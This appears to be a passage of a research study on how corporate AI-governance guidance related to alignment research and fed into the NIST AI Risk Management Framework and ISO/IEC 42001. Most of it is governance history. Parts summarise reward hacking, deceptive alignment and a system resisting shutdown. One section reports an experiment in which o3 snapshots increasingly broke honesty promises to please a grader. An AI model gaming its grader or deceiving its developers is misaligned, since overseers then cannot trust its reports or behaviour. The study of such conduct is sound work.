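Human review and scalable oversight are less alike than they seem. A loan reviewer corrects one decision and may leave the model unchanged, whereas Amodei and colleagues wanted a system to learn good behaviour from a few careful judgements, which they treated as an unsolved training problem. Sokalski and colleagues happened to use a similar phrase when they called "sound and scalable supervision" relatively easy, but they were writing about older software that follows fixed rules.

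Like the enterprise literature, the alignment researchers of 2016 assumed a competent judge. Ideally, they would have measured a robot's cleaning by how satisfied a user was after examining it for a few hours, and the obstacle was the time this took. Some of them soon took up the harder problem of work that a person could not judge with any amount of time. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. They hoped that a person who could not find a flaw alone could recognise one when an opposing system pointed it out. Companies had no comparable method for judging such work.

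Both literatures concluded that people may be unable to keep up with an AI system. Amodei and colleagues noted that a learning system might take too many risky actions, or take them too quickly, for a person to check each one. Singapore's regulator later gave the same reason for keeping people out of high-speed trading decisions.

KPMG's integrity check would catch a developer who quietly altered what a model predicts, but it would not catch a goal that was wrong from the start, as the hospital algorithm's was.

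Hubinger and colleagues would call the hospital's mistake a failure of outer alignment, meaning the objective the developers wrote differed from what people wanted. Inner alignment was their term for the match between the written objective and the one the trained system has. American bank regulators asked developers to justify their proxies, which came closer to addressing outer alignment than anything KPMG did. None of the business texts discussed here dealt with inner alignment.

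Reward hacking shows most clearly why the kind of system matters. The salespeople in McKinsey's example gamed a credit model by steering weak borrowers towards short loans. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people are rewarded for it. Amodei and colleagues applied the same law to the AI system itself. A credit model cannot game its own measure, because it cannot influence which loans go bad or how the bank records them, but an agent that writes software and also runs the tests on it can game those tests.

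A bank's shutdown plan also relied on the model doing nothing to prevent the shutdown. PwC treated detecting a malfunction as the only difficulty, which was correct for the systems of 2019.

### Did business authors ignore alignment research?

Business authors had heard of technical alignment research, and six texts from the period dealt with it in very different ways.

| Text | What it includes |
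|---|---|
| KPMG, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) | Mentions Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, then turns to practical risks |
| EU expert group, draft guidelines (2018) | Discusses self-improving AI that loses its alignment with human values |
| McKinsey, *Confronting the risks of artificial intelligence* (2019) | Mentions general intelligence once, as a possible achievement |
| KPMG, *Controlling AI* (2019) | No alignment research among its 11 footnotes |
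| PwC, web page on responsible AI | Lists "malevolent AI" and recommends ordinary risk controls |
| *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) | Explains the five problems of Amodei and colleagues |

Of the six texts, the four from consultancies mentioned technical alignment research only in passing or not at all, and the two that engaged with it came from elsewhere. The texts were not chosen at random, so they can't show how common each approach was. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* a landmark and describes experiments on side effects. But Roman Yampolskiy, who co-wrote it, had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI for years, so the paper is weak evidence that the research had reached business advisers.

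The footnotes in KPMG's *Controlling AI* show what its specialists read. Three cite KPMG's own studies, two cite a Forrester survey, two cite the same Wall Street Journal article, and two cite European official documents. The remaining two cite technical papers: the one that introduced LIME, and one relating neural networks to a method from theoretical physics. No footnote cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, though specialists who could find the physics-related paper could have found it too.

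The European Union's expert group came closest to joining responsible AI with technical alignment research. The European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018), released for public comment that December, had a subsection on potential longer-term concerns, which the group described as "highly controversial" among its own members. The examples were artificial consciousness, machines that make their own moral judgements, and general AI that improves itself without supervision.

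The group explained the last of these in a footnote, in terms Russell might have used. Even if designers carefully built in human values, nothing would guarantee that those values survived repeated self-improvement. The group thought such events might be very unlikely but very harmful, and suggested investing in research to reduce the uncertainty.

The consultation drew over 500 comments. The final guidelines of April 2019 kept a short passage on longer-term concerns and called for regular reassessment, but dropped the explanation of how a system might lose its alignment. They moved the examples to a footnote, which added that many people considered them unrealistic. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger, the group's philosopher, called the final text "a compromise of which I am not proud" but still thought it was the best in the world.

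In July 2020 the group turned the guidelines into a self-assessment checklist for companies. One question is whether the company has a "stop button" or another way to abort an operation safely. The checklist does not include Russell's question of whether the system would have any reason to prevent people from using such a control, which the developer of a credit model could have answered with a simple "no."

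### Why the two stayed apart

The systems companies were using explain most of the gap. Amodei and colleagues wrote that systems which only make recommendations have "relatively limited potential to cause harm", and most enterprise models only made recommendations or scored cases. The hospital algorithm, which also only made recommendations, suggests that they underestimated the risk. If the systems were the main reason for the gap, business texts should have started to cover alignment once companies began using more capable systems, and by 2023 they had.

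Legal exposure reinforced the pattern. A bank could lose a lawsuit over discriminatory lending or pay a large fine under the GDPR, but it faced no fine for deceptive alignment. In McKinsey's surveys, companies most often worked on cybersecurity and regulatory compliance, which fits this explanation.

Accountants and alignment researchers had different training and readers, but this separation mattered less than one might expect. Google employed people on both sides, and ideas could pass between the two groups when someone had a use for them. For example, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites earlier work on the hidden costs of maintaining machine learning by a Google engineering team under D. Sculley, who then co-wrote *The ML Test Score*.

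Alignment researchers had little to offer a company. Amodei and colleagues said they strongly supported work on fairness, privacy and security, then set it aside. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tested learning systems in small simulated grids. The systems became good at earning the reward they could see, but failed the tasks where that reward differed from what the designers intended. The researchers expected this because the systems weren't designed to handle the difference. The paper demonstrated the problem clearly, but gave a bank no guidance on what to log, whom to appoint or when to refuse a vendor.

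The best defence of the business literature is that it dealt with harm that was already happening. Critics of alignment research similarly argue that money and attention spent on unlikely catastrophes are not available to people whom an algorithm is wrongly refusing today. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) calls this the distraction argument. There was also a practical reason to leave out deceptive alignment. A control must be testable, and in 2019 nobody could test a model for deceptive alignment, so an auditor who added it to a checklist would have collected signatures without learning anything about the model.

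The strongest argument for the alignment researchers is that it takes years to work out how to supervise a system that may be working against its supervisor, so a company that starts when it buys such a system has started too late. Management frameworks also last longer than the software they were written for. KPMG's framework discussed AI in general, not just credit scorers, and described algorithms becoming more autonomous and insight that "far exceeds the capabilities of the human mind".

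Roytburg and Miller also describe a scoping argument, in which engineers complain that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into software. That complaint is somewhat justified for the ethical principles of the period but much less so for the business guides, which existed to turn principles into procedures.

The business literature had the right priorities for its time, but it was a mistake not to state that its controls assume a system that does nothing to defeat them. With one sentence saying so, later readers would have known when to stop relying on the advice.

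### Attempts to connect them

Several researchers thought the division between near-term and long-term concerns was a mistake. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that people working on either should pay more attention to the connections between them. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) points out that "long-term" can describe a future technology or a distant effect, and that people who merge the two meanings neglect the distant effects of present technology. For example, a simple credit model that lenders use for 50 years could shape which families own homes, but neither camp would have considered it part of its subject.

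In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrowed from law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. For example, a lawyer worried about biased lending and a researcher worried about deceptive AI could both want companies to keep tamper-proof logs, without having to settle which worry mattered more.

The most practical attempt was a 2020 report by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors on how AI developers could make their claims verifiable. They recommended outside audits, audit trails, shared records of incidents, and payments to people who find bias or safety problems in a system. An internal auditor at a bank would have recognised most of these. The proposals could serve both camps because a company's claims about fairness and safety both need evidence that an outsider can check.

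Academic researchers in AI safety and AI ethics remained largely separate. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 45% of the papers used only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms and 9.5% both. Among researchers with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields.

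The 83.1% probably overstates the separation. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the keywords in their papers, so writing a safety paper together moves both co-authors towards the "safety" label. The method itself therefore produces some of the agreement between co-authors. By the same classification, 51% of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields.

The concentration of links suggests that contact between the fields depended on a small number of people. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from their data, the share of collaborations that stayed within one field rose to 90.7%. The data cover conference papers, so they are only indirect evidence about consultants and accountants, who rarely publish at such conferences.

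Business books took up alignment when large language models arrived. The first chapter of *Responsible AI in the Enterprise* (2023) has a section called "The AI alignment problem". The next chapter, "Algorithms Gone Wild", opens with quotations about superhuman machines from the physicist Stephen Hawking, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. It then turns from those dangers to hiring tools, facial recognition and biased language models, which are the risks discussed in 2019 with some additions.

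Alignment researchers also engaged with governance work. They sent comments to NIST while it was writing its framework, and Russell, the leading critic of machines with fixed objectives, endorsed *Governing the Machine* (2025), a guide to corporate AI governance that Eitel-Porter wrote with two others. Russell said readers could instead pay consultants "gazillions of dollars" for something less useful. His endorsement shows goodwill but is weak evidence of influence.

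### An omitted problem, measured

The business guides left out one tendency that researchers could measure by 2026. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied whether models learn to aim for whatever their grader rewards, the grader being the automated process that scores their answers during training. This is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves exactly like one that does what the developers intended.

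Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

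They tried this on snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in its training:

| Snapshot | Broke promise when grader rewards completion | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

More training made the model far more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded. In a separate set of 14 coding tests, its tendency to follow the grader also rose over training, while its response to beliefs about other parties changed comparatively little. This difference makes it less likely that the later snapshot was simply better at absorbing the documents.

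Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests for a higher score. It shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

The o3 snapshots had not had safety training, so the figures don't describe the product OpenAI's customers used. They also don't establish deceptive alignment, because Højmark and colleagues did not try to distinguish a model that treats approval as an end in itself from one that seeks it to protect some other objective. Only the latter fits the case that Hubinger and colleagues feared. The experiment does support one of Hubinger and colleagues' three conditions, that a system can form a model of what training rewards and act on it against its developers' wishes.

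The later snapshot would have passed KPMG's integrity check, because nobody had tampered with its data or changed its goal. The tendency grew during ordinary training. The test that revealed it requires retraining two copies of the model. A bank could do that with a model it had built or downloaded, but a bank that rents access usually has to rely on the developer to run the test and report the result.

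## Which of its ideas entered the NIST AI Risk Management Framework?

NIST, the US standards institute, released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It had already posted a concept paper and two drafts, and it also posted the letters it received while writing the framework. Anyone can use these documents to check whether an idea from the enterprise literature reached the framework or merely resembles something in it.

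Documented influence means that a citation, a submission, a change between drafts or a shared author links an earlier text to the framework. A parallel is a similarity without any known link. For example, KPMG in 2019 and NIST in 2023 both wanted AI to be fair and explainable, but this is only a parallel because nearly everyone else who wrote about responsible AI wanted the same.

Documented links also differ in strength. A letter to NIST shows only that NIST received an idea. The evidence that NIST took the idea from the letter is stronger if the idea first appears in the next draft, and much stronger if that draft repeats unusual wording from the letter. A letter sent after NIST had already published the idea cannot be its source.

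### Two years of drafting

Congress directed NIST to develop a voluntary framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. NIST began on 29 July 2021 by publishing a request for information in the Federal Register, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (NIST, 2021), which listed 12 topics for comment. It extended the deadline to 15 September (NIST, 2021) and received 106 responses.

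NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) followed in December. NIST then released two drafts, both titled *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), the first in March and the second in August. It invited comments on each document. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a technology trade association, commented in all four rounds. So did a group of Berkeley researchers, who listed their earlier letters in UC Berkeley's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 2nd Draft and Initial Draft Playbook*. The list of commenters NIST (2022) posted in May also includes OpenAI and the Institute of Internal Auditors.

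NIST summarised the first 106 responses in October 2021 and quoted some of them, including those of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), Deloitte, Microsoft and the personnel software company Workday. The quoted responses did not necessarily have much effect. In the passage NIST quoted from *Request for Information* (2021), BCG said that companies might increase their market share by practising responsible AI and telling their customers so. It had been making this case to clients since 2020. BCG's letter gave no answer under the question about what makes AI trustworthy, and it approved the attributes NIST had proposed for the framework without suggesting changes.

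NIST's summary also misattributes two passages. It credits a passage on global catastrophe to the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, and one on "safe, ethical, and effective" AI to the Berkeley researchers. The Chamber's letter, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework Request for Information* (2021), contains the second passage and nothing about catastrophe. Barrett, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) discuss catastrophe on the seventh page of the Berkeley letter, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST evidently swapped endnotes 4 and 5 of the summary.

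There were fewer independent opinions than responses. ITI (2021) and the Chamber, writing a week apart, both proposed "policy prototyping" (trying out a draft policy with companies before adopting it) and described it in nearly the same sentences. Accenture's *Comments to National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2022) shares several sentences with the Chamber's letter.

### Four functions and one loan model

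Version 1.0 divides the work into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) and lists 72 specific outcomes under them. The invented bank could use them as follows.

Under Govern, the bank decides who is accountable for its AI and how much risk it will accept, keeps an inventory of its AI systems, and trains its staff. Most of this should be in place before anyone builds the loan model.

Under Map, the lending department writes down what the score is for, who will use it, whom it affects and how the bank decides on loans now. Suppose loan officers currently decide, and 7% of the loans they approve default. If a repaid loan earns $600 and a default loses $5,400, as before, the bank earns $180 per loan on average. The bank can stop here if it sees no need for a model.

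Under Measure, the bank has people who did not build the model help test it. They find that only 5% of the loans it approves default, which raises earnings to 300 dollars per loan. But self-employed applicants to whom the model gives an 8% chance of default actually default 14% of the time. The bank expects to earn 120 dollars on each of these loans but loses 240, so if it makes 500 of them a month, it loses 120,000 dollars instead of earning 60,000.

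Under Manage, the bank chooses a response. It can avoid the risk by sending self-employed applicants back to the loan officers, reduce it by retraining the model on better income data, or pay an insurer to cover some of the losses. It can also accept the risk, which would be tempting because the bank still earns 120 dollars more per loan overall with the model than it did with the officers. Whatever it chooses, the bank monitors the results and keeps a way to switch the model off.

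NIST does not say which response is right. A bank that had promised under Govern to fix any such gap would have to act. Another bank could accept the same gap, record its reasons and still be following the framework, even though the borrowers who default would be just as badly off there.

### Tracing the ideas

| Idea | First appearance in NIST's texts | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Fit AI into existing risk management | Request for information, 2021 | Documented for ISO 31000, parallel with the consultancies |
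| Stages of a system's life | Concept paper, 2021 | Documented for the OECD, parallel with McKinsey |
| Independent challenge | Initial draft, 2022 | Documented for bank supervisors |
| Comparison with the status quo | Concept paper, 2021 | Parallel |
| Comparison with human performance, as a named problem | Version 1.0, 2023 | Documented for Accenture, with a gap |
| Unmeasured risk is not automatically high risk | Version 1.0, 2023 | Documented for ITI |

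Consultants had told companies to build on the risk procedures they already had. NIST had the same idea before it received their letters. Its July 2021 request already listed as a goal that companies could use the framework within their broader risk management. NIST borrowed the framework's structure from its own earlier guidance on cybersecurity and privacy, and its concept paper cited ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management.

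The best objection to this approach came from Chris McClean of Avanade, a consultancy that Accenture and Microsoft founded, who annotated a copy of the initial draft. He pointed out that a company's risk register lists risks to the company, so people who add AI to it may leave out harm to anyone else. The company will then tend to protect its own assets first when it decides where to spend money. American bank supervisors had likewise written their 2011 guidance to protect the bank. NIST kept the advice to integrate AI into enterprise risk management. It also asked companies to consider harm to individuals, communities and the environment, though this helps only if someone records those harms in the register.

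The documented source for NIST's life-cycle stages is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), though McKinsey had similarly sorted its fifteen risks into five stages of a system's life. NIST's concept paper had four stages, from pre-design to deployment. ITI complained that "deployment" covered too much, since a system's release, years of operation and retirement bring different risks. For the second draft, NIST adapted and cited an OECD scheme. ITI may also have had some effect. It again asked for attention to retirement when commenting on the second draft, and NIST added an outcome on decommissioning systems safely under Govern in version 1.0.

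**Governance roles.** The most useful ideas about who should check whom came from banking. In the initial draft, NIST wanted teams to "actively challenge and question steps" in a system's design, and preferred that people who had not built the system assess its benefits and risks. The Playbook, NIST's companion guide to the framework, discusses both "effective challenge" and the three lines by name, and documents the influence by citing SR 11-7, the bank supervisors' 2011 guidance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had recommended SR 11-7 to NIST in 2021 as a model for companies outside finance, though NIST's staff may well have already known about the guidance, which was official and ten years old.

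McClean also objected that the initial draft grouped the people who operate a system with those who evaluate it, contrary to the three lines. The second draft replaced those groups with roles at each stage of the life cycle, and in version 1.0 NIST described separating a model's builders from its validators as best practice. The change followed McClean's comment and matched it, but many others commented in the same round, so the comment was probably one of several influences.

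Version 1.0 also recommends an inventory of AI systems, which was not among the second draft's governance outcomes. SR 11-7 is a likely source. ITI had separately asked for a way to decide which systems the framework should cover, and a company also needs an inventory to make that decision.

### The human baseline

In a letter of April 2022, Accenture argued that NIST should compare an AI system with the manual process it replaces, rather than look at the system's error rate in isolation. It called this the "human-baseline approach". Its example was software that decides medical claims with 90% accuracy, when the current manual process "may only be 75% accurate".

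Part of the idea was already in NIST's drafts. In its concept paper four months earlier, NIST had proposed comparing an AI system with the status quo and counting "the cost of not using AI". The initial draft, which Accenture was answering, kept the comparison. The April letter added the name and the focus on how accurately people do the same job.

The second draft appeared after the letter and still had no such passage in its discussion of risk measurement. Version 1.0 has one, under the heading "Human baseline", where NIST wrote that managing the risks of systems meant to augment or replace human activity requires some baseline for comparison. The shared term and the order of events make this documented influence, but something unidentified prompted the change between August 2022 and January 2023. Accenture had also answered NIST's first two rounds and may have raised the idea earlier.

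NIST cautioned that a baseline is hard to apply systematically because AI systems perform tasks differently from people, a point missing from Accenture's example. In the letter, the staff get 250 of 1,000 claims wrong and the software gets 100 wrong. If 100 of those claims concerned a rare disease, and the staff got 25 of them wrong while the software got 60 wrong, the software would be much better overall but more than twice as bad for those patients, and a company that compared only the two averages would miss this.

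Accenture is right that a 10% error rate means little by itself. A company that rejects the software because of its 100 errors keeps a manual process that makes 250. But whoever chooses the baseline has an advantage in this comparison. If the manual process is bad because the insurer employs too few people, the software only has to do better than an understaffed office.

In the same paragraph, Accenture recommended a human in the loop to improve accuracy. NIST was less confident, and its second draft warns that experts who review a system's output may be unable to oversee it if they had no part in building it. The experiments on automation bias support this warning. The draft also suggests collecting data on how often people overrule a system and why, which is nearly the same record SR 11-7 had asked banks to keep.

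### What the trade associations won and lost

The trade associations left the clearest traces in the wording. A sentence in the concept paper that credits voluntary frameworks with building and protecting "trust at the heart of AI-driven systems" matches one in the Chamber's letter except for two tiny changes. This is the strongest kind of documented influence, but it had almost no importance because the sentence described nothing for companies to do and was gone by March.

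ITI had more success on risks that nobody can measure. In September 2022 it asked NIST to acknowledge the lack of consensus on "robust and verifiable measurement methods" and to state that being unable to measure a system's risk does not make the risk high. Version 1.0 uses the same phrase to make the first point. NIST included the second but corrected it to say that an inability to measure risk does not imply that a system's risk is either high or low.

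NIST's extra words, "or low", change what a company may conclude when it has no test for a danger. Under ITI's wording, the company could treat the danger as no obstacle to launch, whereas under NIST's it can conclude only that the risk is unknown. ITI's stated worry was that regulators or managers would halt useful products for lack of data, and NIST's version addresses this without implying that an unmeasured risk is low.

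In 2021, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged NIST to aim at mitigating risk, since no technology can eliminate it, and recommended "risk triage", or sorting uses by how much risk they pose. The framework's second draft added that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive and can make "risk triage impractical". Accenture had also recommended triage that April, so the Chamber can't be given sole credit.

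NIST refused other requests. The Chamber wanted it to stop listing "avoiding risk" as a possible response, arguing that avoidance is infeasible for any technology, but NIST kept it in every version. The Chamber confused avoiding all risk, which is impossible, with avoiding the risk of one product, which a company can do by not releasing it.

ITI's most persistent request was for a fifth function, "Respond", to deal with incidents. It said it had asked for this since the concept paper. In its comments on the second draft, ITI explained that a company needs a separate plan for degraded models, security breaches and unexpected harm, and that this work involves different people from ordinary risk management. It argued that companies will take these tasks less seriously if they are part of a broader function. NIST's cybersecurity framework treats responding and recovering as separate functions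 for similar reasons.

Version 1.0 still has four functions. It puts response and recovery under Manage, including a procedure for risks that nobody had identified in advance. This covers the same tasks, and a fifth heading would not have made a company do them. But ITI had a point about emphasis, because the invented bank could spend months on the first three functions before launch and write only one line about what to do if its model starts refusing everybody.

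### The alignment researchers' part

Two of the six signatories of the 2021 Berkeley letter were from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Stuart Russell works. In it, Barrett, Gilbert and colleagues asked NIST to cover risks to democracy and human rights, as well as the risk of global catastrophe. They wrote that AI systems would become harder to control safely as they became more capable. They also described a more immediate danger, that one general model might be used in many critical services and fail in all of them at once.

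Other letters to NIST made related points, including those from the Future of Life Institute and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Englander and Wang (2021), in *Comment Template for Responses to NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, warned that advanced systems might find novel solutions that satisfy the stated objective "but which may not satisfy what we actually want". Their form cites the 2019 paper on learned optimization by Hubinger and colleagues, so the argument behind deceptive alignment did reach NIST. On the same form, a colleague recommended the Basel Accords, the international rules on bank risk. The form also includes a complaint that companies' lists of principles often end up as "mostly a PR piece", a problem that also came up in the interviews with ethics staff.

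These letters had a visible effect within three months. In the concept paper, NIST mentioned "catastrophic risks to society" and the need to ensure "the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems". Several submissions had asked for attention to such risks, so their influence as a group is documented, but there isn't enough evidence to credit any one of them.

NIST also named "aggregate risks" from unlikely but very harmful events, which a single company can easily miss. Suppose 1,000 companies each run a system with a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a disaster. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one disaster in a year is

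1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 9.5%

Over ten years, the chance of at least one disaster among the 1,000 companies is about 63%, yet each company could reasonably rank the risk last in its own register. If all 1,000 rent the same underlying model, their risks are no longer independent. Disasters may then be rarer, but one fault can cause many at once.

NIST left both the catastrophe passage and the sentence on alignment out of the initial draft of March 2022. The second draft, published that August, mentioned catastrophe again in a narrower role. It said that development and deployment should stop safely where harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring or "catastrophic risks are present", until the company has sufficiently mitigated the risks. Version 1.0 keeps this rule. In a 2021 submission, the Berkeley researchers had asked for guidance on avoiding systems with unacceptable risks. That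 request and the later change to the draft connect them to the rule.

Berkeley researchers Barrett, Hendrycks, Newman and Nonnecke also wrote their own guidance, *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, and circulated it in 2022 while NIST was still drafting the framework. Three of the four had signed the 2021 letter. The paper offered NIST detailed recommendations on identifying unintended uses and misuse, making impact assessments cover factors that could lead to catastrophe, and reporting those factors. Version 1.0 left out most of that detail. The Berkeley group later published its own profile, a guide to applying the framework to general-purpose AI.

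The rule that did survive is stricter than anything in KPMG's or McKinsey's 2019 texts, but a company would struggle to apply it because version 1.0 sets no threshold for catastrophic risk. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so the company that wants to launch a system also decides whether the rule applies.

Englander's warning about objectives is less evident in the framework. The closest passage in the second draft, a remark that AI systems may have "emergent properties" or unintended consequences, is at most a parallel. From the initial draft onwards, NIST asked for mechanisms to disengage or deactivate a system that does not perform as intended, but it did not address whether the system might work against them, the question Russell had raised in 2019.

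The Berkeley group's clearest contribution to the wording concerned who should identify risks, not catastrophe. The group had recommended a diverse, multidisciplinary team "representing multiple departments of the organization", together with a diverse set of outsiders. The concept paper has the same phrase and the same advice about outsiders, and later versions kept the requirement for diverse teams but worded it differently.

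### Criticism of the framework

Version 1.0 was well received. In reactions that NIST collected, the Chamber called it essential to developing trustworthy AI, and Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, praised the open process. Both had reasons to like a voluntary framework. People who commented on the drafts had already seen its main weaknesses.

The most serious problem is that a company can follow the framework without meeting any particular standard. Accenture asked NIST to recommend thresholds and specific controls, and ITI wanted criteria for judging how risky a use is. NIST replied, in effect, that tolerable risk depends on the use, the organisation and the law. This is true of a framework meant to cover both a loan model and a factory sensor, though NIST could have given worked examples with numbers. The Playbook adds suggested actions, but it is also voluntary.

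ITI also doubted in 2021 whether NIST was writing about risk at all. It warned that trustworthiness "should not be a proxy for risk management", because a company can't learn what might go wrong from a list of good qualities. McClean gave a concrete example a year later, noting on the second draft that transparency reduces risks and so makes little sense as a category of risk. Version 1.0 still has a long section on seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. They give companies a common vocabulary, but the invented bank would learn more from asking which applicants its model could harm.

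Nobody has shown that using the framework reduces harm. In the second draft, NIST left measuring the framework's effectiveness to future work. ITI and the Chamber had suggested getting some early evidence by having companies try out a draft and comparing the results. Even a small trial could have given 20 companies the same flawed model and counted how many found the flaw with the framework and how many without it.

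### Generative AI and agents

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework mainly addresses separate systems, each with a purpose that somebody could map. ITI pointed out in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared, that this approach fits general-purpose AI badly, because the company deploying such a system decides much of what it does and the developer has less control over the effects.

In July 2024 NIST published a profile for generative AI, which applies the framework's four functions to 12 risks, including false statements that sound confident, help with making chemical or biological weapons, and leaks of personal data. The profile lists more than 200 suggested actions and is far more detailed than version 1.0. NIST limited it to risks for which evidence already existed and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. A public draft that April had mentioned mis-specified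 goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems, but the final version did not. This was the second time NIST had raised the subject in a draft and then dropped it.

That limit is defensible for a company choosing a chatbot, since the company can't test for a danger nobody has observed. The limit also means the profile will tend to lag behind the systems. By 2026, Højmark and colleagues had measured a model learning to side with its grader against its developers, so that danger is no longer speculative.

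The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Version 1.0 has a governance category on workforce diversity, so carrying out the plan would affect the passage whose wording is most clearly linked to the Berkeley researchers. The framework remains voluntary, although some state laws now refer to it, and NIST has promised a formal review by 2028.

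Companies mostly want NIST to extend the framework to agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that almost all the main respondents to a NIST request on agent security, including Amazon, Microsoft and ITI, preferred adding to existing NIST guidance over creating a new framework. Companies that have already organised their work around the framework's four functions have an interest in keeping them, but extending the framework is also quicker than starting again.

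BCG's 2021 letter had been mostly about the commercial benefits of responsible AI. This time BCG made the most useful observation, arguing, according to the Technology Policy Institute, that the question had moved from what a model can generate to what a system is permitted to execute. Under Map, a bank with a payment agent would then have to list every account the agent can reach and every action it can take there. Under Measure, the bank would also have to try to make the agent exceed those permissions.

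## Which of its ideas entered ISO/IEC 42001?

A company can fail ISO/IEC 42001, unlike the NIST framework. An auditor examines how the company runs itself, because ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard. It sets requirements for how an organisation makes policy, assigns duties, assesses risk, audits itself and improves, but it sets no level of accuracy, fairness or safety for any product. ISO 9001, the best-known management system standard, takes the same approach to quality. A pump factory certified to ISO 9001 must have a procedure for dealing with defective pumps, but the standard does not limit how many pumps may be defective.

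The consultants of 2017-2021 had recommended procedures much like those in ISO/IEC 42001, and the standard covers nearly all their main topics. There is very little documented evidence that they influenced it. The committee that wrote the standard did most of its work in private, and its members and the consultants drew on the same older traditions of auditing and risk management.

### Seven clauses and 38 controls

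The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard on 18 December 2023. IEC (2023) lists it at 51 pages. The contents list in ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) shows the requirements in clauses 4 to 10.

| Clause | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Determine its role, who has a stake in its AI, and the scope of the system |
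| 5. Leadership | Set an AI policy and assign duties |
| 6. Planning | Assess and treat risks, and assess effects on people |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and documents |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the assessments and treatments it planned |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, audit itself and report to top management |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures to meet the requirements |

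Annex A adds a catalogue of 38 controls under nine objectives, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). The compliance vendor Konfirmity lists the nine subjects as the company's AI policy, its internal organisation, resources, the assessment of impacts, the stages of a system's life, data, what the company tells outsiders, how it uses AI, and its suppliers. Annex B explains how to carry out the controls. Annex C lists sources of risk, including drift and lack of explainability, two subjects the consultants often raised.

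ISO/IEC 42001 defines a control as a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk". The definition comes from ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, and is close to what KPMG's auditors meant by the word. A note beneath it says that controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect, a limitation that few of the business guides stated as openly.

### A bank applies for a certificate

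The invented bank from the earlier examples could seek a certificate for its lending, but it would first have to determine its role. Gierl (2026) writes in *ISO 42001* that this step sets the standard apart from ISO's other management standards. Gierl works for Schellman, a firm that issues certificates. A bank that trains its own loan model is a producer of AI, while one that pays to use another company's score is a customer, and different controls will matter to each. Loan applicants also have a role, as "AI subjects".

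The bank then decides the management system's scope, meaning which activities it covers. It might include lending but leave out its chatbot. Similarly, when Amazon Web Services announced its certificate in November 2024, it said the certificate covered four named services. Anyone relying on a certificate needs to read the scope first, because even a genuine certificate may not cover the system they are buying.

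**Risk assessment.** The bank must set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, then assess the consequences for itself, for individuals and for society. This is wider than the American bank supervisors' 2011 guidance, which was meant to protect the bank. But the bank chooses the criteria. Suppose its loan model wrongly refuses 40 sound applicants a month. If the bank tolerates up to 50 a month, the risk is acceptable, even though 480 people a year lose a loan they would have repaid. A rival with a limit of 10 would have to fix the same model, and both banks could be certified.

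A separate impact assessment process covers what the system could do to individuals, groups and societies, both in its intended use and through "foreseeable misuse". The bank should consider what a refusal means for a family, and whether salespeople might game the model. Intended use and foreseeable misuse both concern what people do with a system, so an AI agent that finds its own unwelcome way of finishing a task fits neither category very well.

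**Statement of applicability.** The bank next lists the controls it needs, checks the list against Annex A for omissions, and justifies each control it includes or leaves out. It can also add controls of its own. A bank that built its loan model entirely in-house might try to exclude the controls on suppliers, but an auditor should object if the bank buys credit histories from an outside bureau. Management must approve the plan for treating the risks and accept any remaining risk.

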